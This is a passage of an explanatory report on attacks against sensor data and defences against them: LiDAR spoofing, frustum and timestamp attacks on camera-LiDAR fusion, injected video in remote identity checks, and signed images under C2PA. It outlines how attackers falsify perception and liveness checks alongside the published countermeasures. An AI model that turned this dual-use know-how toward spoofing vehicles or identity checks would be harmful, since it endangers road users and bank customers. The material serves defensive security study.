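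Manufacturers introduced varied timing and recognisable pulses to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other, so they had no reason to make the patterns hard to guess. Sato and colleagues' estimates imply that the XT32 can distinguish only about five gaps. More complex patterns would need more pulses per measurement. Doubling the number of pulses would double the laser power, which could endanger people's eyes, and dividing the same power among more pulses would shorten the sensor's range. Older proposals face similar trade-offs. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* lists suggestions from 2017, such as firing in random directions and changing the form of the pulse, and notes that their proposers acknowledged drawbacks.

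Even a perfect pulse check would show only that the light came from the sensor. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* describes an attack in which every return was genuine, yet a specially shaped object on a vehicle's roof hid the whole vehicle from LiDAR detection with an 80% success rate. False data can also enter without any light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that electromagnetic interference can affect a LiDAR's receiving circuit, internal monitors and beam-steering parts. A check on the incoming light may not detect interference that enters after the light is received.

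### Recovering from an attack

A flood of false pulses should be easy to notice, because it turns a region of the point cloud into random scatter. Sato and colleagues suggest measuring this randomness and slowing the car when it is too high. But detecting the attack does not recover a pedestrian missing from the point cloud. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that the point cloud alone no longer contains enough information to recover the scene, since false points look statistically like real ones. It proposes using the full waveform, which is the record of how much light reached the sensor over time, before the sensor reduces it to points. The waveform may still contain a real echo even when a stronger false pulse has determined the point.

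A second LiDAR can also fill in missing points. Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues simulated a car with one, two or three LiDARs whose views overlapped, and applied two removal attacks to one of them. With three sensors, the attacks' success at hiding vehicles fell by about 83%. The simulations did not include the flooding attack. Sato and colleagues object that an attacker could use several devices, and that manufacturers tend to avoid overlapping views because LiDARs interfere with each other. Neighbouring cars could provide the second view instead, as Zhang, Li and colleagues propose in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023), but this raises the question of how far to trust those cars' reports.

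Some checks use sensors that lasers cannot reach. Many robots and vehicles find their position by matching each LiDAR sweep to earlier ones, so false points can make them register movement that did not happen. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) compare the movement implied by the LiDAR with that measured by inertial sensors, which detect acceleration and rotation from inside the vehicle. They report that this accurately detected their own new attack and greatly reduced the resulting position error. The comparison protects the vehicle's position estimate, but inertial sensors cannot detect whether a pedestrian is in the road. For that, the car needs another sensor that can observe the same scene, usually a camera.

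## When camera and LiDAR agree on a false object

A car with both a camera and LiDAR can compare their data to detect false laser returns, which do not put a pedestrian in the camera image, or a picture projected onto the road, which adds no points to the LiDAR data. *WARNING* (2022), an article from Duke University's Pratt School of Engineering, describes such cross-checking as a common safety strategy. It works well if the two sensors make their errors independently, but an attacker can prevent that independence.

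### How much agreement is worth

Suppose an obstacle is present at a given place on the road 1% of the time. The camera and the LiDAR each detect a real obstacle 90% of the time, and each reports one in an empty place 1% of the time. A detection is then 90 times as likely with an obstacle as without one. The odds of an obstacle start at 1 to 99, so one detection raises them to 90 to 99, a probability of 48%. If the errors are independent, a detection by the second sensor multiplies the odds by 90 again, raising the probability to 99%.

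Independence here means that the camera's error rate in an empty place is still 1% when the LiDAR has already made an error there. That is no longer true if one attacker causes both errors. Let $a$ be the probability that an attacker creates matching false detections in an empty place, and let $e_C$ and $e_L$ be the ordinary error rates of the camera and the LiDAR. Then

$$P(\text{both detect} \mid \text{empty}) = a + (1-a)\,e_C\,e_L$$

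The table shows the probability that the obstacle is real, assuming that the attack does not affect the detection of real obstacles.

| Value of $a$ | After one detection | After two detections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 88% |
| 1% | 31% | 45% |

Better sensors do not solve this problem. If $a$ is 1% and engineers cut each sensor's ordinary error rate by 90%, two detections still give only a 45% probability that the object is real, because the attacker causes nearly all the false agreements.

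### One camera box fits many distances

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, first tested fusion by simulating an attacker who adds false LiDAR points without matching them to anything in the camera image. Three of the four fusion detectors tested generally accepted fewer than 5% of the false objects. The fourth, EPNET, was much more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

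The researchers then placed the false points in line with a real car. A camera with a focal length of $F$ pixels projects a point at sideways offset $X$, height $Y$ and distance $Z$ to the image position

$$u = \frac{F X}{Z}, \qquad v = \frac{F Y}{Z}$$

Doubling $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ leaves $u$ and $v$ unchanged, so a box around a car in the image could contain a car at many distances. The space that projects into the box is a pyramid with its tip cut off, called a frustum. In a frustum attack, the false points lie inside this space, in front of the real car or behind it. Fusion software may then combine these points with the camera's detection of the real car.

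This attack leaves the camera untouched. The camera correctly detects the real car, but that detection is not evidence of a second object at the false distance. The attacker only needs to know roughly where the real car is.

In one simulation, a car 25 metres ahead returned 238 LiDAR points. The researchers added 20 randomly scattered points about 7 metres behind it, and a fusion detector called Frustum PointNet reported the car at the false position. This detector reports only one object per camera box, so it no longer reported the car at its true position.

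### Tests on eight detectors

Hallyburton and colleagues tested eight detectors spanning six architectures. Three used only LiDAR. One divided space into cells, one processed individual points, and one used a view from above. The other five combined LiDAR with a camera in one of three ways. Some used bounding boxes from the camera image to select LiDAR points, some merged intermediate features from both sensors, and Apollo combined the final detections from separate networks.

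For every detector except Apollo, the researchers simulated attacks on each detected car in a set of recordings, more than 75 million attacks in all. They varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and placed them from 10 metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it. A car counted as attackable if at least one combination created a false object. Nearly 100% of cars 15 to 40 metres away were attackable with every detector. An attacker on the road would not know in advance which combination would work, so a single attempt on an attackable car could still fail. The smallest number of points that worked averaged less than 20 for most detectors.

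The attack also got past defences designed to detect false LiDAR points. The table shows what share of successful frustum attacks still worked after the researchers added CARLO or Shadow-Catcher, and what share of real objects Shadow-Catcher wrongly rejected. All the detectors use both camera and LiDAR except PointPillars, which uses only LiDAR.

| Detector | Attacks that passed CARLO | Attacks that passed Shadow-Catcher | Real objects rejected by Shadow-Catcher |
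|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum ConvNet | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Frustum PointNet | 99.8% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNET | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |
| PointPillars | 100% | 91.0% | 68.0% |

A version of PointPillars with the SVF defence accepted 90.3% of the attacks. Duke University's project web page, *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, adds that a fourth defence, LIFE, would probably fail too. LIFE is the most relevant of the four because it compares camera and LiDAR data directly, but Hallyburton and colleagues did not run it. They argue that it compares the sensors in the image plane, where the false points are consistent with the camera, and they cite a warning by LIFE's designers that it can miss false points behind real objects.

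These tests have two weaknesses. The researchers rebuilt CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher because the original code was not available. They also placed all the false points 5 to 16 metres behind the real car, which blocks most of the beams that could expose a false object as transparent. The car would not block those beams if the false object were in front of it. When the researchers tested Apollo in a simulator, they did put the false object in front, and the car Apollo was driving braked hard and stopped in its lane. The results therefore do not show whether CARLO would have prevented that stop.

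The researchers used real hardware to move a cluster of false points to different distances behind a car, but the LiDAR and the laser device were stationary. Miroslav Pajic, who worked on the study, told Pratt School of Engineering that there was little risk of anyone setting up lasers to trick passing cars. He considered the risk much higher for military vehicles, and warned that many cars could be at risk at once if attackers learned to create the points without a laser.

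### False data in both sensors

An attacker who falsifies both sensors does not need a real car in the right place. Earlier researchers designed solid objects whose shape and texture misled a camera and a LiDAR together, but they needed detailed knowledge of the perception model to do so. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) instead proposes using a separate source of interference for each sensor to produce matching signs of an object that does not exist.

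The attack targets a form of early fusion that projects each LiDAR point onto the camera image and attaches the visual features at that pixel to the point. A 3D detector then processes the combined data. If false points project onto a false picture of a pedestrian, the software gives them a pedestrian's visual features.

Khan and Hasan simulated the sensor outputs without attacking any physical sensor. They took 400 scenes from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, and added cars and pedestrians from other KITTI scenes as false objects. They placed each object 20 to 40 metres ahead of the recording car by pasting its picture into the camera image and adding matching points to the LiDAR data. An attack succeeded if the detector reported the right kind of object at the intended place with a score above 0.5.

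| False object | Scenes | Detected | Success rate | Mean score when detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 200 | 176 | 88.0% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 | 83.0% | 0.56 |
| Total | 400 | 342 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

Khan and Hasan call these scores alarmingly high. That is fair for vehicles, but the mean for pedestrians is only slightly above 0.5, and the average includes only detections that scored above 0.5. Khan and Hasan also report that pedestrian scores peaked around 0.7, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 0.56.

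It is also unclear whether the false camera image contributed anything. The 3D detector, PointPillars, was designed for LiDAR alone, and Hallyburton and colleagues tested it that way. Khan and Hasan describe their version as part of an early-fusion system, but they do not report how often it would have accepted the false points without the false image. One of their illustrations shows the detector detecting a false pedestrian, and the caption mentions only the added LiDAR points. If the points alone had also succeeded in about 85% of scenes, the experiment would show only that realistic LiDAR points fool a LiDAR detector, which researchers already knew.

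An experiment could settle this by running the same scenes with only the false points, with only the false picture, and with both in different places. If matching false data succeeded clearly more often than false points alone, that would show the agreement between the sensors mattered. Without that comparison, the 85.5% does not measure how easily an attacker can defeat fusion.

### Genuine data with the wrong time

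Sensors can also mislead a car when all their measurements are genuine but come from different moments. A camera may take 30 images a second while a LiDAR completes 10 sweeps, so the fusion software has to decide which image belongs with which sweep. It usually pairs the data with the closest time stamps and accepts a pair if

$$|t_C - t_L| \le \tau$$

where $t_C$ and $t_L$ are the time stamps of the camera image and the LiDAR sweep, and $\tau$ is a set tolerance, such as 0.1 seconds. The software never learns the true capture times, $u_C$ and $u_L$. If an attacker changes a time stamp, the two stamps can match while the true times are far apart.

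Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, call this attack DejaVu. The attacker needs access to the car's internal network. They can then disrupt the clock that the sensors share, take over a sensor's computer and change its time stamps, or impersonate a sensor and resend old data with new time stamps.

Even a short delay matters at driving speed. A car moving at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds, so a LiDAR sweep that is 0.1 seconds old shows a parked car ahead 1.4 metres too far away. If the detector draws a 4-metre box around the parked car, the box from the old sweep and the correct box overlap along only 48% of the length they cover together. Shahriar and colleagues also illustrate how a detector can use an old sweep to report a pedestrian who is no longer in the camera image.

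Shahriar and colleagues measured the effect with mean average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or puts boxes too far out of place. For MVXNet, a fusion detector tested on KITTI, a delay of one LiDAR sweep reduced the score for cars from 84.1 to 9.7. Because misplaced boxes also lower the score, this drop does not mean that the detector missed nearly all the cars. Delaying the camera instead had almost no effect, which suggests that this detector makes little use of the camera to locate objects.

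BEVFusion, a newer detector tested on nuScenes, scored 88.8 for cars without an attack. Delaying the LiDAR by one frame reduced this to 30.5, and delaying both sensors by one frame reduced it to 9.6. In the second case the camera and LiDAR agree, but both show the scene one frame late. Comparing the sensors cannot detect an equal delay in both, so the car also needs to check how old the data is.

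Researchers measured the effects on driving only in simulation. Shahriar and colleagues fed old LiDAR data with new time stamps to the Autoware driving system. In one run, the simulated car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They give no success rates for these runs.

### Time stamps as part of provenance

Provenance includes when data was captured, so a false time stamp is false provenance even if the data comes from the stated sensor and its content is unchanged. A digital signature that covers only the image or point cloud would not expose the attack. If the signature also covers the time stamp, an attacker who resends an old sweep cannot give it a new time without invalidating the signature. If the attacker keeps the original time stamp, the software can reject the sweep as too old.

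But if an attacker has changed the sensors' shared clock, even an uncompromised sensor will sign the wrong time. An attacker who controls a sensor's computer may be able to make the sensor sign anything. Shahriar and colleagues therefore recommend combining signed time stamps with sequence numbers and several independent clocks, such as satellite time and a clock in each sensor.

They also built a detector that uses the content of the data. It converts camera and LiDAR data into a shared representation, then compares each of the last three camera images with each of the last three LiDAR sweeps, which gives nine similarity scores. A one-class support vector machine, a method that learns the range of normal examples, raises an alarm when the scores form an unusual pattern.

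For constant delays, the detector had an AUC of 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes. For random delays, the AUC fell to 0.92 and 0.88, because some of the altered pairs still looked normal. The researchers trained the detector on half of the attack-free test data and tested it on the other half, so its performance in unfamiliar places is uncertain. They also did not test an attacker who chose delays to evade it. Content and origin checks complement each other because the detector may detect a mismatch after an attacker changes the shared clock, while a trustworthy time stamp can reveal that both sensors are equally late.

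### What fusion still contributes

Fusion makes many attacks harder even when it does not stop them. A frustum attack needs a real object in the right line of sight. In the attack that Khan and Hasan propose, the attacker must estimate the relative positions of the two sensors, align both false signals, deliver them within about a tenth of a second of each other, and keep adjusting them as the car moves.

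Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on Sensing in Autonomy*, measured how fusion affects the rate of dangerous incidents. In their tests on recorded drives, malicious software inside the LiDAR altered its data but had no access to the camera. Adding a false object caused a dangerous incident nearly 99% of the time when the car relied on LiDAR alone, and about 40% of the time with ordinary fusion. A frustum attack raised the rate with ordinary fusion to 60%. Replaying old LiDAR data in reverse succeeded nearly 50% of the time with or without ordinary fusion.

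The researchers then changed the fusion method. One design measured disagreement between the sensors, which reduced the success rate of false-object attacks to less than 30% and of replay attacks to less than 20%. Another used the camera image to estimate each object's distance, tracked camera and LiDAR objects separately, and compared the tracks. It prevented the dangerous outcomes of all the attacks they tested.

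The second design addresses the weakness that the frustum attack exploits. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide spans 90 pixels at 20 metres but only 67 at 27 metres, so its size in the image is evidence against a false position 7 metres farther away. This distance estimate is less useful against a shift of one metre, because real cars differ in width. The experiments with printed patches and single-image depth suggest that an attacker might also falsify the estimate.

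Checks over time make the attacker's task harder too. Many trackers predict where an object should be and reject a new detection if it is too far from the prediction. Hallyburton and colleagues used the measure

$$g = z^\top Q^{-1} z$$

where $z$ is the difference between the detection and the prediction, and $Q$ describes how much error the tracker expects. This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance described earlier. In a one-dimensional example with an expected standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a 99% threshold accepts differences of up to about 1.3 metres. An attacker can stay within that limit by moving the false object gradually, since each accepted detection also shifts the next prediction. In one simulation, the tracker accepted eight of ten false detections over two seconds and predicted a collision about a second later.

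A third sensor helps if the attacker does not control it. Two cameras with overlapping views can measure distance without LiDAR, so they could expose a frustum attack. But Spencer Hallyburton told the Pratt School of Engineering in 2022 that no software had been validated well enough to decide when the cameras and LiDAR disagreed, or what the car should do if they did. Full protection would also require several pairs of cameras around the vehicle.

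In the earlier calculation with $a$ at 1%, two detections gave a 45% probability that the obstacle was real. If an independent third sensor with the same error rates detects nothing, the probability falls to about 8%. This may not change the decision to brake, because 8% is far above the threshold of about 0.1% calculated for projected pedestrians. Ignoring every object that one sensor missed would also make it easier for an attacker to hide real objects. With detection rates of 90%, two independent sensors both detect a real obstacle only 81% of the time, while at least one of them detects it 99% of the time. When there is enough distance, the car can respond to lower confidence with a milder action, such as slowing down while it collects more measurements.

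## Replaced video in remote identity checks

A car can compare its camera with a LiDAR, but a bank that opens an account online usually receives only one video of the applicant's face. The applicant chooses the phone and controls its software, so a fraudster may control everything between the lens and the bank's server.

### How a remote face check works

An applicant photographs an identity document, or lets the phone read the portrait from a passport's chip, and then films their own face. Software converts both faces into embeddings and accepts the applicant if the two are similar enough. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) allows the software to match the wrong person in at most 1 comparison in 10,000 and reject the right one in at most 1 in 100. It is the volume on identity checks in NIST SP 800-63-4, which guides US federal agencies and the identity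 services they use.

These limits apply to people who show their own faces. A video of the real account holder should match the document, whoever sends it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards and certifies products, defines a similar error rate, and its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) warns that this rate gives no information about deliberate attacks. A service therefore also has to establish that the person was in front of the camera at the time, which the industry calls a liveness check.

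A fraudster makes a presentation attack by holding a mask or a second screen up to the camera, and an injection attack by replacing the camera's video. Under the European technical specification CEN/TS 18099, partly reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the replacement happens before the software extracts facial features.

A mask may have visible edges, and a second screen may add glare or a pixel pattern. Injected video may have none of these traces. It can be an unaltered recording of the real account holder, which a perfect detector of computer-generated faces would accept.

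Injection is also easier to repeat, because nobody has to hold up a mask for each attempt. Chris Allgrove, chief technology officer of Ingenium, makes this point in Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026). He adds that one online community for sharing methods has 45,000 users. Ingenium tests injection defences, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but the argument about repetition does not depend on that figure.

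### Three points of injection

At the FIDO Alliance's Authenticate conference in 2026, Allgrove described three points where an attacker can replace the video: the camera feed, the app or the device it runs on, and the connection between the app and the remote service that makes the decision (Biometric Update, *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes*, 2026).

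Allgrove also divides the methods into six classes. Four use a false or modified capture device: software virtual cameras, hardware virtual cameras, external video capture cards, and emulators (programs that imitate a phone). The other two replace data from a genuine camera, one by changing how the app's functions behave and the other by intercepting the data on its way to the service. According to Allgrove, emulators mostly fail against systems that look for injection. Fraudsters can also use injection to replace the picture of the identity document.

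A defence may cover only one of the three points. Encrypting the connection stops an outsider from changing the video in transit, but a compromised app will encrypt false video too. Vendors also disagree about what they are responsible for. Allgrove told the conference that some consider the data beyond their scope once the app has processed it. A bank that buys its app from one company and its face matching from another could therefore have a gap that neither checks.

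### Evidence in the video and evidence about the device

CEN/TS 18099 distinguishes the injection method, which is how false data enters the system, from the injection instrument, which is the false data itself. Defences against the instrument examine the video for signs such as blurred edges around a swapped face or lip movements that do not match the sound. Like the detectors of altered images described earlier, they depend on traces that attackers have a reason to remove.

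The test data can also be misleading. Stephanie Schuckers, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, told the same conference about her laboratory's work on face-swapping apps. With one app, every frame matched the person it was meant to imitate. Another app's output looked convincing at a glance, but it could not follow the user's movements and no frame matched. Schuckers said that most of the fakes in existing benchmark collections did not match their targets either. A detector that catches those fakes may be catching attacks that the face comparison would have stopped anyway.

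Defences against the method examine the device and the capture software. Temoshok and colleagues say a service should detect, for example, virtual cameras, emulators and jailbroken phones, whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions. Other evidence comes from the session. In *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, Ali Haider, who works for an identity-check vendor, cites a 2024 alert from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The alert's warning signs include a third-party webcam plugin during live verification and a location that does not match the identity document.

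Device checks can detect injection even when the video is flawless, but software on a compromised phone can falsify the results. Device attestation reduces this problem by having protected hardware in the phone sign a statement about the software the phone is running. On a computer with an external camera, the statement may cover the computer but not the camera. Experts in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* say that attestation within the camera is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because many consumer cameras are still unprotected.

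### Shapes reflected in the eye

A service can also send a challenge whose answer must appear in the video. The FIDO Alliance mentions coloured lights in a random order and a phrase that the user did not know in advance. In a version Schuckers presented, the phone's screen shows a series of random shapes, and the camera records their reflections in the user's eye along with the face. The service then checks that the right shapes appear in the right order.

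If there are $k$ possible shapes and the screen shows $n$ of them, a recording made beforehand matches the sequence with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{k^n}$$

With eight shapes and a sequence of four, the chance is 1 in 4,096. FIDO limits users to five verification transactions, so an attacker with five recordings would have about a 1 in 800 chance of succeeding. This assumes the service always reads the reflections correctly.

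The service chooses the challenge sequence after the session begins and knows when it sent the sequence, so it does not need the phone's clock to check the video's timing. In the timing attacks on cars, the software had to rely on a time stamp that an attacker could change. A correct answer shows that the video was made after the service sent the sequence, but not that a camera recorded it.

A fast generator could still pass this check. The phone has to receive the sequence to display it, so an attacker who controls the phone can send the sequence to software that adds matching reflections to a false face. Schuckers argues that the software has to do this in real time, without knowing the next shape. A service could try to detect the extra processing time, but that is difficult from a distance. At 30 frames a second, a genuine reflection appears within a frame or two, or about 33 to 67 milliseconds.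 If delays on a mobile network vary by 100 milliseconds, the service has to allow for that variation, which leaves enough time for a generator that needs 50 milliseconds. The app could measure the delay more precisely on the phone, but a compromised phone could falsify that measurement.

The reflection is also small. The front of the eye acts as a convex mirror with a focal length $f$ of about 4 millimetres. An object of width $h$ at distance $d$ produces a reflection of width

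$$h' = \frac{h f}{d + f}$$

A shape filling a phone screen 70 millimetres wide, held 300 millimetres from the face, makes a reflection in the eye 0.9 millimetres wide. If the face is 150 millimetres wide and spans 700 pixels of the video, the reflection is about four pixels wide. Glasses, daylight or a poor camera could easily hide it from the service, and an attacker needs to fake only a few pixels convincingly.

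Schuckers said the method "really raises the bar" for attackers, but the conference report gives no success rate for attackers or honest users. FIDO expects such challenges to make injection harder and to help mainly against less sophisticated attacks.

### Why a mask test does not measure injection defences

In a laboratory test of presentation attacks, a genuine camera films every false face. A product can score perfectly by recognising paper, screens and masks, even if it never checks where the video came from. A clean recording injected by an attacker shows none of these, so the test result cannot predict how often the product will accept injected video.

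The same software may still stop some injected videos. Temoshok and colleagues say that a forged video also has to pass the presentation checks, which makes the attack harder, but that these checks are not sufficient. CEN/TS 18099 allows presentation checks to count as part of an injection defence. A laboratory has to inject video to measure how much they contribute, because this can't be inferred from a product's score against masks.

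Conversely, a good result against injection does not show that a product would reject a mask.

### What the standards require

Three published documents and one draft govern most of this testing. They differ mainly in whether anyone has to attack the product by injection.

| Document | Status | Masks and screens | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN/TS 18099 | Published November 2024 | Outside its scope | A laboratory attacks the product |
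| FIDO requirements, version 4.1 | Published January 2025 | 14 types of attack; at most 7% accepted for each type and less than 4% overall | The laboratory checks the vendor's documentation |
| NIST SP 800-63A-4 | Published July 2025 | Less than 7% accepted | Required controls, with no maximum acceptance rate |
| ISO/IEC 25456 | In development | Likely to follow CEN/TS 18099 | Likely to follow CEN/TS 18099 |

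Under CEN/TS 18099, the laboratory tries several injection methods and instruments and tests whether the product accepts legitimate users. It rates attacks by factors including the time, expertise and equipment they need and the attacker's access to the product and to the victim's biometric data. The specification excludes evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that store secret keys. A product can therefore pass without any test of the hardware that device attestation depends on. CEN, the European standards committee, approved the specification provisionally for three years. After two years, CEN's members will comment on whether to make it a full European standard.

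FIDO's requirement is much weaker. The vendor must document its protections against injection and replay, and the laboratory must verify the documentation. The FIDO Alliance says that future versions may include penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. The FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 as active, although Schuckers described a version 5.0 at the conference. Biometric Update lists the changes in version 5.0 as more test subjects and lower error limits, which bring FIDO closer to NIST's guidelines.

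Under FIDO's limits for masks, an attacker's chance of success can still rise with repeated transactions. If a particular type of mask succeeds in 7% of transactions and the five permitted transactions are independent, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.93^5$, or about 30%. The real figure is probably lower, because a mask that fails once is likely to fail again.

NIST requires identity services to use technical controls that increase confidence that a genuine sensor produced the video, and to analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery. Services must test their automated analysis on forged and genuine media, and give the rate of missed forgeries to any organisation that relies on the service and asks for it. NIST recommends, but does not require, authenticating the sensor or using device attestation. When an employee conducts the check by video call, the service must also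 introduce random cues, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face.

Under these rules, the service must look for evidence of a false camera even when the match is good. But NIST does not specify how much that evidence should change the decision. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has turned the rules into criteria that an assessor can check, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

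Some European schemes are stricter. France's certification for remote identity checks, for example, requires penetration testing that includes injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*.

ISO/IEC 25456 should eventually provide an international test. The scope in its ballot text, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, closely follows the European specification. Work formally began in March 2025, and Allgrove estimated in early 2026 that a mature standard was almost two years away. Biometric Update reports that the standard will probably grade attacks by complexity.

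A joint working group is writing the standard because biometrics experts and security experts test differently. According to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025), biometrics experts estimate how often an attack succeeds over many attempts, while security experts check whether they got in. A low overall success rate may not show how vulnerable a product is to injection. If a product stops 97 of 100 injection attempts but the three successes all used one method, an attacker who learns that method may succeed nearly every time.

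### Government tests and vendors' claims

The best independent measurements come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs at a test facility in Maryland. RIVR tested six active systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 passive ones, which do not. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only four of the 18, three active and one passive, accepted few enough attacks to meet the department's minimum standard.

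The passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest users. An active system from Idemia Public Security accepted 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of honest users. Another active system accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of honest users, just above the 5% limit. Comparisons between active and passive systems are uncertain because the tests differed. The passive test used previously recorded samples, while the active test covered the whole capture process with real users, according to a vendor's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026).

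None of these figures measures injection, because the attacks used photographs, displays, face masks and similar techniques, according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR*. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reports that the department is now adding deepfakes and AI-generated IDs to the programme. The new tests will measure injection defences only if the testers substitute deepfakes for the camera's video, rather than showing them to the camera on a screen. NIST is still working on how to measure such defences. In April 2026 it was seeking a researcher for a project on measuring deepfake detection and injection prevention, according to Michigan Tech's *PREP0003810 Research Associate* (2026).

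Without government figures, most of the available numbers come from companies with something to sell. A market report by Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence forecasts more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* repeats a vendor marketing chief's claim that injection attacks were about five times as common as presentation attacks in 2022. The marketing chief attributes the claim to an agency report. Counts of detected attacks also omit those that succeeded unnoticed, so a rising count may partly reflect better detection.

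Vendors' test results need similar caution. iProov (2026) reports that its product passed an evaluation under CEN/TS 18099 by Ingenium, an outside laboratory, and rejected 1.3% of legitimate users. The outside evaluation is more credible than an internal test, but the vendor chose which results to publicise. Allgrove himself warns that such tests provide less assurance as attacks change, so laboratories need to repeat them regularly.

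### Costs for honest applicants

According to iProov, the European specification allows a product to reject up to 15% of legitimate users. At that limit, a bank with 10,000 honest applicants could turn away 1,500 of them. If the product wrongly rejected only 1.3% of legitimate users, and ten of 10,000 applicants used injection, a system that caught nine of the ten would still flag about 130 honest people, or 94% of everyone flagged.

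Device checks tend to reject the same honest people repeatedly. Someone whose phone is too old for attestation will fail every time, whereas a blurred selfie can be retaken. The checks can also reject people who have modified their phones for harmless reasons or who use a virtual camera to blur the background on video calls. NIST requires that face recognition perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population, but it sets no comparable limit for owners of particular devices.

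Haider explains that a mobile app can usually check more about its device than a web page can, and he advises organisations to ask vendors what they can detect on each channel. If a service accepts weaker evidence from browsers, fraudsters have a reason to use them, but refusing browsers excludes applicants who have no suitable phone.

A service can reduce these problems by responding to suspicious device data with another check instead of an automatic rejection. FinCEN cautions that a single warning sign is not proof of wrongdoing. Haider suggests asking for a new video from another device, calling a number the bank has verified separately, or inviting the applicant to a branch. Low limits on new accounts also reduce what a fraudster gains from a successful attack.

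Victor Mendez, the marketing chief behind the claim about 2022, would replace the video with identity data signed by a government or other issuer. This would prevent a fraudster from inventing a person, because the service could check the signature. But the signature shows only that the issuer approved the data. A thief who can unlock a stolen phone containing the signed data could present it, so the service still needs a way to check who is holding the phone.

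## Cameras that sign their images

Unlike a bank, which has to accept video from a phone that the applicant controls, a camera maker controls its own hardware. It can build in an origin check that marks every picture with a code linking it to the camera that took it. Some news photographers already use such cameras, and an industry body has written specifications for protecting live video in cars in a similar way.

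### One photograph, from capture to checking

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, a newspaper crops it, and a reader wants to know where it came from.

The camera first computes a hash of the image file, which is a short number that depends on every bit of the file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whatever the size of the picture. If someone brightens a single pixel, about half of those bits change. A forger would have to try about $2^{256}$ pictures, or about $10^{77}$, to find a different one with the same hash.

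The camera then signs the hash with its secret key. RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, shows the principle. The public key consists of two numbers, $n$ and $e$, and the secret key is a third number, $d$. The signature $s$ on a hash $h$, and the check that anyone can make, are

$$s = h^d \bmod n, \qquad s^e \bmod n = h$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. Take $n = 33$, $e = 3$, $d = 7$ and a hash of 2. Since $2^7$ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 29, the signature is 29. The reader's software computes $29^3$, or 24,389, which leaves a remainder of 2 and so matches the hash. If someone has altered the photograph so that its hash is 5, the check fails. Anyone can work out $d$ from these small numbers by factoring 33 into 3 and 11, so real systems use an $n$ of more than 600 digits.

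A forger who copied a camera's secret key could sign any picture on an ordinary computer. Manufacturers can prevent this by keeping the key in a protected chip, which signs hashes on request but never releases the key.

The reader's software also has to verify whose public key it is using. A certificate links the key to a manufacturer or product, and an organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate with its own key. The software has a list of authorities it accepts. It uses the authority's public key to check the certificate, and then the camera's public key to check the photograph.

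When the newspaper crops the picture, the hash changes and the camera's signature no longer matches the file. The editing software therefore adds a second record, signed with its own key, which describes the crop, refers to the camera's record and contains a hash of the new file. The reader can check the new hash. Without the original file, however, the reader cannot recompute the camera's hash and has to rely on the editing software's claim that the newspaper only cropped the picture.

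The best argument for signing images is that nobody has to judge whether a picture looks real. Detectors of altered images rely on traces that attackers can learn to remove, and better image generators may leave fewer of them. A better generator does not help a forger produce a valid signature. The forger has to obtain a key or get a genuine device to sign a misleading image.

### What C2PA records and requires

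C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification sets a common format for these steps. Each record, called a manifest, contains assertions, which are separate statements about such things as the camera, the edits and the hash of the image. A claim lists the assertions, and the device or program signs the claim. If an editor builds a picture from several others, the manifest can list them as ingredients, each with its own history if it has one. Version 2.3, from December 2025, added support for live video.

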